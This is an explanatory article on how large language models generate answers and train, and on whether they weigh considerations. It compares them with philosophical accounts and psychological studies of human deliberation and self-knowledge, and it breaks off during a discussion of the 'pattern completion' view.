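# Text prediction and deliberation in language models

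## How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every small piece of text that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

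People ask language model assistants for advice as well as facts. Someone who types "Should I take the job offer in another city?" may get several paragraphs about salary, rent, a partner's career and the distance from ageing parents, followed by a recommendation. The answer has the form of deliberation, but researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the model deliberates. Some hold that it can weigh considerations, which means counting each relevant reason for or against an option according to its importance and choosing by the balance. Others hold that it only produces text that reads as if it had done so. Both sides appeal to facts about how the model works, which the job question can illustrate.

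### Tokens and the single pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, often with the preceding space attached, so the job question is about ten tokens long. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The list of possible tokens is fixed before training, and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts its usual length at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens.

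The model's input includes more than the user's question. The software first adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant. Claude's is thousands of tokens long. Any earlier conversation comes next, then the question, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the user mentioned a sick mother ten messages ago, that sentence is still in the input.

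Each token then becomes a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which every layer updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it, a step called attention. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". In the job question, attention can bring information about the sick mother to the end of the text, where the answer starts. After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

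A pass is one trip through the model's layers, and its depth is fixed. The job question gets as many layers per token as "What is two plus two?" does. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) treats the pass as a circuit of constant depth. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider, so more work happens in parallel, but it adds no sequential steps. This limit matters for problems where every step needs the result of the one before. One of the paper's test problems resembles following five cups through a long series of shuffles. Small transformers that had to name the final arrangement in a single pass succeeded on short series and failed on long ones, though models with more layers handled longer series.

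In the standard design, a model can get more sequential steps only by writing a token and reading it back. Some newer designs loosen this limit. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers looped transformers, which send their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly and so gain sequential steps without writing anything.

### From scores to a first word

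The scores from a pass can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose only three tokens could begin the answer to the job question: "Yes", with a score of 2.0, "No", with 1.0, and "It" (as in "It depends"), with 0.1. Raising e to each score gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.2. Dividing 7.39 by 11.2 gives "Yes" a probability of about 0.66.

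| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| No | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| It | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last column shows the effect of temperature, a setting that the model's operator chooses. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax, which changes the probabilities of the three tokens but not their order. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2, the gaps between them double, and the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.86. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so at 2 the probability of "Yes" falls to about 0.50.

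The software then has to pick one token. It could always take the most probable one, called greedy decoding, and the same text would then always get the same reply. The chapter *Large Language Models* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook explains that this is uncommon because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. The software could instead draw at random, strictly by the probabilities, but a real vocabulary contains thousands of very unlikely tokens, which together come up often enough to produce odd sentences. The usual compromise is to draw at random with the temperature lowered somewhat.

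Because of the draw, two people can send the identical question and get opposite openings. At temperature 1 the chance that one of them gets "Yes" and the other "No" is 2 × 0.66 × 0.24, or about 32 per cent. At temperature 0.5 it is still about 20 per cent. (Real assistants seldom open such an answer with a bare verdict, so the example exaggerates how visible the split would be.)

The software adds the drawn token to the text and runs the model again, so every later probability depends on that token. After "Yes", words that introduce a case for moving become more likely and a paragraph in favor of staying becomes less likely, while "No" has the opposite effect. The loop never changes a token once it has been added, although the model can still write "On the other hand" and reverse the answer. The loop runs until the model produces a special end token. Developers put this token at the end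 of every training example, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes, which is how the model learns where texts stop.

The random step only selects among probabilities that the network has already computed, so the draw doesn't rule out deliberation before it. The split of 0.66 to 0.24 might reflect the salary and the sick mother, or it might reflect how often advice columns open with "Yes", and the loop is the same in both cases.

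### Learning from existing text

The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, uses existing text: web pages, books, encyclopedias and computer code, often trillions of words of it. The task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. At each position in the training text the model computes its probabilities, and the training program looks up the one that the model gave to the token that really followed. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability:

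loss = −log P(true next token | text so far)

With the numbers above and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.42 if the text continued with "Yes", 1.42 if it continued with "No" and 2.32 if it continued with "It". A probability of 1 for the right token would give a loss of 0. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss and continues with the true text, whatever the model would have guessed.

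The average loss under this penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, so pretraining pushes the model towards those frequencies. Suppose that 60 per cent of the training passages resembling the job question continue with "Yes" and 40 per cent with "No". A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98, because its loss is large whenever the passage continues with "No".

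Next-token probabilities also fix the probability of a whole text, since the probabilities of its tokens multiply:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

If "Yes" has probability 0.66, a comma after it 0.5, and "but" after that 0.3, then the probability that an answer opens with "Yes, but" is the product of the three, about 0.10. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that any distribution over whole documents can also be rewritten as a next-token distribution, so, statistically, a model that predicts each next token perfectly has also learned the distribution of whole documents. They also prove that minimising the next-token loss yields a model whose output no checker of limited size can distinguish from the training text over a window of any chosen length. Their proof is for recurrent networks, an older design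 than the transformer, and larger windows require larger models.

In an example from the same paper, the equivalence fails for a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that plans the whole sentence first can pick two primes, multiply them, and write everything down in order. A model that produces tokens from left to right is given the product and must factor it before continuing, which is computationally impractical for large enough numbers. The order of a text therefore affects how hard it is to write, as when a verdict comes before its reasons.

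Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. This training covers a great deal, because completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic and filling in the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature. But a base model is close to useless as an adviser. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which someone asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a reasonable continuation, since lists of such requests exist on the web. A base model given the job question might likewise continue with a second question, or with personal details like those in a forum post.

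### From base model to assistant

In post-training, developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human ratings or checkable results. They usually use these three in that order.

Developers first train the base model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, written by people or other models. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count. This is still next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. After this training, the model tends to answer questions.

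Next, the model writes two answers to the same question and a human rater marks the better one. With the job question, a rater might prefer an answer that asks about savings and family to one that says "Go for it!" The developers use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will like. This network then scores millions of new answers. The ratings are only comparative, so a preferred answer can still be wrong. In one public dataset, the preferred answer to the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies, and the rejected answer is just "Yes".

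To make use of the scores, developers switch to reinforcement learning. The procedure differs from training on examples in what the model learns from: it writes its own answers, and the feedback concerns how good those answers were. In the terms of *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the language model is the agent and the reward model serves as its environment. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives the standard objective, which in words is:

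average reward of the model's answers − λ × distance from the earlier model

The distance term measures how far the output probabilities have drifted from those of the model trained on example answers but not yet on feedback, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. Without this term, training could lead the model to produce strange text that happens to score well. The feedback covers a whole response at once, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* notes, and builds on the earlier training on example answers.

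In the last stage of training, the reward comes from an automatic test that checks whether the sum is right, the program runs, or the essay has the thirty sentences the instruction asked for. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and three are correct. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.375. In a simple version of a widely used method called GRPO, each correct attempt counts as 0.625 above the average and each wrong one as 0.375 below. Training then raises the probability of every token in the three correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the other five. It therefore reinforces a pointless detour inside a correct attempt as much as the step that solved the problem. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them because their rewards are the same.

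The job question has no answer key, so a model's answer to it must come from pretraining, example answers, ratings, and whatever carries over from training on mathematics and code.

### What the probabilities mean afterwards

In a base model, a probability of 0.66 for "Yes" estimates how existing text of this kind continues. Training on example answers keeps that meaning and changes the text that it refers to. Reinforcement learning removes it. From then on 0.66 is how likely the model is to write "Yes", given what earned reward in training, and no body of text exists whose frequencies it is supposed to match. (Whether that means the model has stopped being a predictor is itself in dispute.)

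In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer, or to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct, with how often the answer was correct. A model is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across seven tests was 0.163. Further training on example answers cut the gap to 0.034, but further reinforcement learning on the same material made the probabilities less reliable. They attribute this to each update moving probability towards whatever scored slightly better, so that after many updates a small advantage becomes near-certainty. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) cites a finding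 by Damani and colleagues that rewards based only on the final outcome degrade calibration.

The damage varies between tests, though. GLM-4, another open model in the same comparison, had gaps below 0.04 on three of the seven tests but a gap of 0.315 on trivia questions without supporting text. The distorted probabilities also still carried a good deal of information about which answers were correct. In Qwen3-4B, before any repair, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 81 per cent of the time.

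These tests all had right answers. For the job question, an assistant's 0.66 describes what the assistant tends to write, not the share of sensible people who would say yes or the chance that the move will turn out well.

### Why models write reasoning first

Most current assistants write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. At first, users had to ask for it by putting worked examples in the prompt. According to Jurafsky and Martin, models are now trained to do it by default. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 documentation that it trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond to the user.

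Writing out reasoning before an answer helps in large part because each pass has a fixed depth. If the first token of the answer is "Yes", the verdict rests on what the layers could compute by that token. If the model first writes 400 tokens about rent, savings and the sick mother, the verdict comes 400 passes later, and each of those passes can use everything written before it. He et al. describe the intermediate tokens as the links that carry information from one pass to the next.

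In two experiments on school mathematics, language models were much more accurate when they wrote out intermediate steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on a model with 6 billion weights, whose accuracy on word problems fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent when its developers trained it to answer directly. In the paper's own test, writing out the steps raised the accuracy of a more recent model with 8 billion weights by 59.9 percentage points.

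Reinforcement learning on checkable results then strengthens the habit. Attempts that contain useful working reach the right answer more often, so training makes the model more likely to write such working, without anyone specifying what it should look like. The reward depends on the final result, not on whether the working accurately describes how the model reached it. Experiments are needed to determine how much the answer depends on the working.

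A model's output still depends partly on chance when it reasons before answering. The random sampling begins in the reasoning, where one user's copy of the model may start with the salary and another's with the parents, and each continues from there.

### Looking inside: activations, probes and steering

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. In Llama 3, they include 4,096 numbers per token at every layer. They differ from the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of its activations exactly, which no one can do for a brain. Working out what they represent is difficult because they have no labels.

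A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information out of a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents the fact that the person asking has dependants, a researcher would collect many versions of the job question, label each one according to whether it mentions dependants, record the model's activations at one layer, and train the classifier to recover the labels. The researcher would then test the classifier on new questions. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one might work out the answer itself from raw traces of the wording. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but Millière and Buckner call this evidence merely correlational, since information can be present without affecting what the model writes.

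Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to see how its output changes. One common way to get the pattern is to average the activations over texts that have some feature, then subtract the average over texts that lack it. The researcher adds the result at some layer while the model is writing. If adding a "has dependants" pattern lowered the probability of "Yes", that would be evidence of a causal effect, which a probe alone cannot supply. Researchers can also erase information. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that removed the distinction between singular and plural from a model's activations, after which the model was worse at matching verbs to their subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Erasure gives more direct evidence of what a model normally relies on, because steering shows what a pattern does when it is added, perhaps at a strength that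 never occurs in ordinary use. A pattern labelled "has dependants" may also carry a good deal of information about age, money or tone of voice.

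## What weighing considerations involves, and how far people do it

Researchers need an account of what weighing considerations involves before they can test whether a model does it. Philosophers have developed one for people, and psychologists have measured how closely people fit it. People often decide by simpler methods, and they are sometimes badly wrong about why they chose as they did.

### Reasons and their balance

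A reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. If someone is offered a job in another city, higher pay counts for taking it, and the distance from ageing parents counts against it. A reason still counts when others outweigh it, so someone who rightly takes the job may still regret the distance.

Benjamin Franklin described a way of weighing reasons in a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was deciding whether to leave Leeds for a post with Lord Shelburne. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, Pro and Con, and filled them in over three or four days. He then estimated the weight of each reason and struck out those that balanced each other, sometimes one reason against two lighter ones on the opposite side. The reasons left over showed him which side was stronger.

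In Franklin's columns, each reason has its own weight. Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), argues that a reason's weight depends on other facts. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but not if someone extracted it by force. The force cancels the reason to keep the promise, though it isn't itself a reason to break it. Similarly, the higher salary stops counting if the new employer is about to go bankrupt. Other facts only weaken a reason, as when a sister moves in with the parents and the distance counts for less. Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), described reasons that concern the weighing itself. Someone who must answer an investment offer late at night may decline because she is too tired to judge it, although her tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is good.

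Weighing also requires the chooser to decide because of the balance of considerations. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action, perform the action, and still not act for that reason. Someone might have good financial reasons for taking the job but take it only to get away from a neighbour. Davidson concluded that the reasons a person acts for must cause the action. He later added that they must cause it in the right way. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope realises that letting go would make him safer, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip slips. His wish for safety caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason.

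If the considerations settle a choice through their weight, then changing one of them enough should change the choice in the expected direction. Someone who weighed the job offer would have stayed for a low enough salary. A list of pros and cons written after the decision may be sensible and complete without having decided anything. On the other hand, weighing doesn't have to happen in words, or slowly. A cyclist who swerves around a pothole, but less sharply because a car is behind, has let two considerations count against each other in a fraction of a second. (Some philosophers would keep the word "deliberation" for conscious thought.)

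### The weighted sum

The simplest formal model of weighing multiplies each difference between two options by the weight of that consideration and adds up the results:

total = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here each d is how much better or worse the new job is than the current one in some respect, and each w is how much that respect matters to the chooser. A positive total favors the new job. Suppose the new job is two points better on pay, one point worse on closeness to family and one point better on how interesting the work is.

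| Consideration | Difference | Weight | Product | Product if family has a weight of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +2 | 3 | +6 | +6 |
| Closeness to family | −1 | 4 | −4 | −9 |
| Interest of the work | +1 | 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | | | +4 | −1 |

Someone who gives family a weight of 4 gets a total of +4 and takes the job, while someone who gives it a weight of 9 gets −1 and stays. So two people can agree on every fact about the offer and reasonably decide differently.

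The plain sum cannot account for facts that cancel or weaken a reason. Including them requires weights that depend on other facts. If the employer's coming bankruptcy sets the weight of pay to 0, the first person's total falls to −2 and the answer becomes no. If the sister's move halves the second person's family weight to 4.5, the total rises to +3.5 and the answer becomes yes. Statisticians call such dependencies interactions and often omit them to keep the model simple.

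### Estimating weights from choices

Few people could write down their weights, but a researcher can estimate them from many choices. Weights obtained in this way are called revealed weights. The usual method, logistic regression, assumes that the total fixes a probability of choosing an option, which allows for some inconsistency:

P(take the job) = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

This is the softmax formula for two options, one with the total as its score and the other with a score of 0. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, +4 gives 98 per cent, and −1 gives 27 per cent.

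The researcher presents many pairs of options, varies the differences independently, and records what the person picks. A program then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. When two offers differ only in pay, by one point, a person whose weight for pay is 3 takes the better offer about 95 per cent of the time, and a person whose weight is 2 takes it about 88 per cent of the time. The researcher can therefore work back from the rate to the weight, and the regression does this for all the considerations at once. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, estimate the weights in language models' choices with the same formula.

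A single choice reveals very little about a person's weights, because taking the job fits weights of 3, 4 and 2 but also fits caring only about pay. The considerations must also vary separately. If every better-paid job is also further from home, no analysis can distinguish wanting more money from wanting to get away. Even good estimates describe a pattern of choices, not the process behind it. Someone who always takes the better-paid job without weighing anything will still get a large weight for pay and weights near zero for everything else.

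### Explanations that miss the cause

The best-known evidence that people misunderstand their own choices comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the expected answer. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the rate of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Students who answered "Tide" explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

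The stockings' position on the table was a cause of the shoppers' choices but not a reason for them, and since the stockings were identical, no reasons favoured one pair over another. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself. A shopper could know that she had compared the knit and the sheerness without knowing what determined the result. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that the evidence was selective and that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied that position had affected them to avoid looking foolish.

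The 1977 paper also describes an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that is closer to weighing considerations. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers rated her and then reported how much each fact had influenced them. For ratings of her intelligence, the average reported influences correlated with the actual ones at 0.94. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

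Other women, who had seen no file, guessed how such facts would influence them. Their guesses closely resembled the readers' reports and were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups relied on shared theories about what influences such judgments. It is common knowledge that good credentials suggest intelligence, so reports about that judgment were accurate. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. However, the experiment compared group averages, so it could not establish whether any individual reader knew how much each fact had influenced her.

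### Reasons for choices nobody made

Choice-blindness experiments test individuals by changing the result of a choice after they have made it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the participant had picked it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent including later detections. Raters found the reasons given for the rejected faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, which could not have explained their original choice.

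The effect extends to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had 160 people rate 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings in place, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of e-mail now appeared to support it. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Even when participants had originally chosen an end of the scale, they accepted almost a third of the reversals.

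But people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on a computer and swapped eight of each participant's choices. In the version with colour photographs, 41 people objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. When they later saw all the pairs again, they identified about 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention, a sign of surprise. With black-and-white faces, people later identified only 29 per cent of such swaps, although their pupils had still widened. Participants can blame a computer for a mistake more easily than a person holding two cards, so these results may not fully apply to the original trick.

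Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, found that people usually keep their original judgment even when they don't notice that it has been altered. They showed 88 people altered versions of their own ratings, and the participants missed the alteration on nearly 41 per cent of trials. When asked soon afterwards to recall their original ratings, the participants gave the altered ones on only 3 per cent.

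The evidence from choice blindness that people don't know what they chose is therefore weaker than it first seemed, but choice blindness is still good evidence of how easily they produce reasons. Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected to a swap during the task. All ten later said they had noticed swaps, and eight said they had still given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer an explanation for this fluency in "Why Do Humans Reason?" (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves to others, persuade them, and judge what they say. On this view, most decisions come from intuition, and people look for reasons when they need to defend them. They tend to look only for reasons that support their side and to stop at the first acceptable argument, because a listener will object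 if it is poor.

"The Selective Laziness of Reasoning" (Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, 2016) tested part of this theory. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. They then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not recognise their own argument rejected it, and they rejected it more often when their original answer had been wrong. People can evidently judge reasons well, at least when they believe the reasons are someone else's. The theory also allows that people may weigh several considerations intuitively before they produce any argument. But if the theory is right, a fluent justification is poor evidence of how a decision was made.

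### When people know their weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared the weights each person reported with the weights their choices revealed. They ran three studies of 300 people each, two about homes to rent and one about films. Participants made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. On average, these ratings correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in the home studies and at 0.57 in the film study.

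Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute and could score almost perfectly by naming it. Without them, the averages in those studies were still 0.75 and 0.82. The film study had a smaller group of single-attribute choosers, and its average without them was 0.52. The results surprised a group of 147 decision scientists, who had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes. None of them had predicted one above 0.80.

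Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them to estimate that participant's weights accurately. The outsiders' average correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for the homes and 0.25 for the films. By Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, the participants therefore had some awareness of how they had chosen.

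The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real influences on a choice are noticeable and plausible, as they are in a table of nine attributes. They had also deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Only their claim that outsiders would do equally well fails here. A defender could reply that people apply theories about themselves, such as "I would hate a small home", without looking inward. Morris and colleagues counter that experience of choosing homes or films did not make people more accurate, and that outsiders of similar age and background guessed no better than other outsiders. They accept that neither finding rules the reply out. A better test would be to change how people choose in a way they could not predict, then check whether they report the change.

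In the same experiments, people often used shortcuts instead of full weighing. The weighted sum best described only 40 per cent of participants. The rest went by one attribute, gave equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noted which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. People knew less about their method than about their weights. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Earlier studies had found poor self-knowledge, but they assumed that everyone used the full sum. Morris and colleagues argue that this assumption made people look less aware than they were.

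These conditions were also favorable. The experimenters told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, the stakes were low, and the attributes were set out in a table, as they seldom are in real decisions. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* found a weaker match among parents choosing between schools. For each of seven attributes, it correlated the weight revealed by parents' choices with the importance parents said it had, and the correlations averaged only 0.39. These correlations compare parents with one another on each attribute, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for homes and films. If the parents had chosen by their stated weights, about 16 per cent of their choices would have been different.

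### Three abilities

Weighing considerations, stating reasons, and knowing what one weighed are different abilities, and people can have one without another. A parent choosing a school may weigh class size against distance and misjudge how much each counted. A participant handed a photograph he didn't choose can give reasons for choosing it. A renter who looked only at price, and says so, knows how she chose even though she didn't weigh price against anything else.

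Each ability also needs its own test. Giving fluent reasons shows only that someone can state them. To test for weighing, a researcher has to vary the considerations and see whether the person's choices change with the balance between them. To test for self-knowledge, the researcher has to compare the weights the person reports with the weights inferred from those choices, and check that an outsider could not have guessed the inferred weights equally well.

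## The view that models only complete patterns

Advice columns and web forums contain millions of written deliberations about jobs, moves and marriages. A model trained to continue such text will produce similar deliberations, including pros and cons, whether or not it weighs them internally. One influential view holds that it does not. Defenders of this view accept that models are useful and often right, but they hold that a model's answer to a question about a job is only a likely continuation of the text, and that any deliberation in it comes from the reader's interpretation.

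### Form without meaning

The view owes its best-known slogan to Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They start from an idea in linguistics, that a language pairs forms with meanings. The word "rent" pairs four letters with a monthly payment. Training text contains only the forms, so a model can learn which forms tend to occur together, but they argue that it has no access to what the forms mean. It therefore combines them "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.)

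The other half of their argument concerns readers. A speaker has something to get across and a rough idea of what the listener knows, and the listener uses this to work out what the speaker means. Readers do the same with a stranger's writing by forming a partial picture of the author. They also do it with a model's output, although on this account nobody with intentions wrote it. Bender and colleagues reproduce a fluent biography of a mercenary leader generated by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and call such text only "seemingly coherent" because the coherence depends on the reader. They also cite experiments in which models passed tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. Those models are long out of date, but the argument about form and meaning does not depend on them.

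Bender still defends a version of this position. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe AI systems by what people build and use them for, and to avoid metaphors of cognition. A writer who followed this advice would say that an assistant had produced text about someone's options, not that it had weighed them.

### What a prompt asks for

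Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) makes a related case through examples. If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model replies "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that the user is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. Someone who types "Twinkle, twinkle" is asking the same kind of question and gets "little star", though there is hardly any fact to know. Similarly, a model can assign a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing any geography. On this view, the job question becomes a question about which words tend to follow messages like that one.

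Shanahan argues that post-training changes this less than one might think. A base model might be equally likely to praise or insult an invented politician called Boris Frump, but after training on human ratings it might call him "a well-known politician". The model then predicts which words that raters would approve of are likely to come next, and it still represents a slightly skewed distribution over human text.

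The mathematics partly supports this. Reinforcement learning of this kind maximises average reward minus λ times the distance from the earlier model. With the usual measure of distance, the ideal result is the old distribution with every answer reweighted:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/λ) / constant

The constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers to the job question each start with a probability of 0.5, and the reward model scores one of them two points higher. That answer's probability rises to 0.88 if λ is 1, and above 0.999 if λ is 0.25. So the trained model is still a reweighted version of its predecessor, but how far it is skewed depends on λ and the rewards.

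*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) rejects a common reading of Shanahan's position, that models are just predictors and so could never have beliefs. Shanahan argues that words like "belief" become more appropriate as a system gains abilities. A simple chatbot can't walk over and see whether a pot is full of water. A system that can look things up, take in images or control a robot is closer to the creatures for which people invented the word.

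The original article also treats reasoning as a harder case than belief, because logic works whatever the words mean. For example, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. People can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives proofs by fixed rules, because the steps of its computation mirror the steps of the logic. Shanahan writes that to trust a language model's arguments in the same way, someone would have to reverse-engineer the model and find a mechanism that also mirrors the logic. This leaves open the possibility that a model could have such a mechanism, which stricter versions of the view deny.

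### Conclusions as a habit of style

Deliberation involves comparing options, so anyone who holds that models only complete patterns has to explain how continuing a pattern could look like comparison. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery, then thick engine oil, and concludes that the battery is the most likely cause based on the user's description, although the user had described only the cold. Floridi, Morley and colleagues regard this conclusion as a conversational move that the model has picked up, since people often finish an explanation by naming the most likely cause.

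A model that ends its advice about a job offer with "On balance, I would take the offer" may be writing the usual ending for such answers. This possibility is the best argument for the view, because it removes the most natural reason to believe that models deliberate. If a model would produce the same paragraphs whether or not it weighed anything, the paragraphs are not evidence that it did or that it didn't. A mechanic who ends a diagnosis with the most likely cause is also following a habit of speech, but she may have compared the causes too.

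### A random walk and three missing capacities

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a stronger claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, a network of points joined by links. The points are tokens, and each link carries the probability of moving from one token to the next. An answer to the job question might step from "Yes" to a comma and then to "but", and in their account its apparent conclusion is only the place where the walk ended. Settings such as temperature change how the walk explores the graph, but they don't give it a goal such as truth.

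They then divide human judgment into seven stages: grounding in the senses, parsing of the situation, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. They argue that models differ from humans at every stage. Motivation, metacognition and value bear most directly on deliberation.

People's emotions and goals give their decisions direction, whereas a model, they write, "does not care about truth, utility, moral implications, outcomes, or death". In their view, training on human ratings makes a model behave as if it had preferences without giving it any. They cite a result in which a model answered that a woman should not be harassed to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted that a woman could be tortured for the same purpose. Torture is worse than harassment, so no sensible weighing of harms against benefits would produce both answers. The two answers make more sense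 if the word "harassed" triggered a learned refusal.

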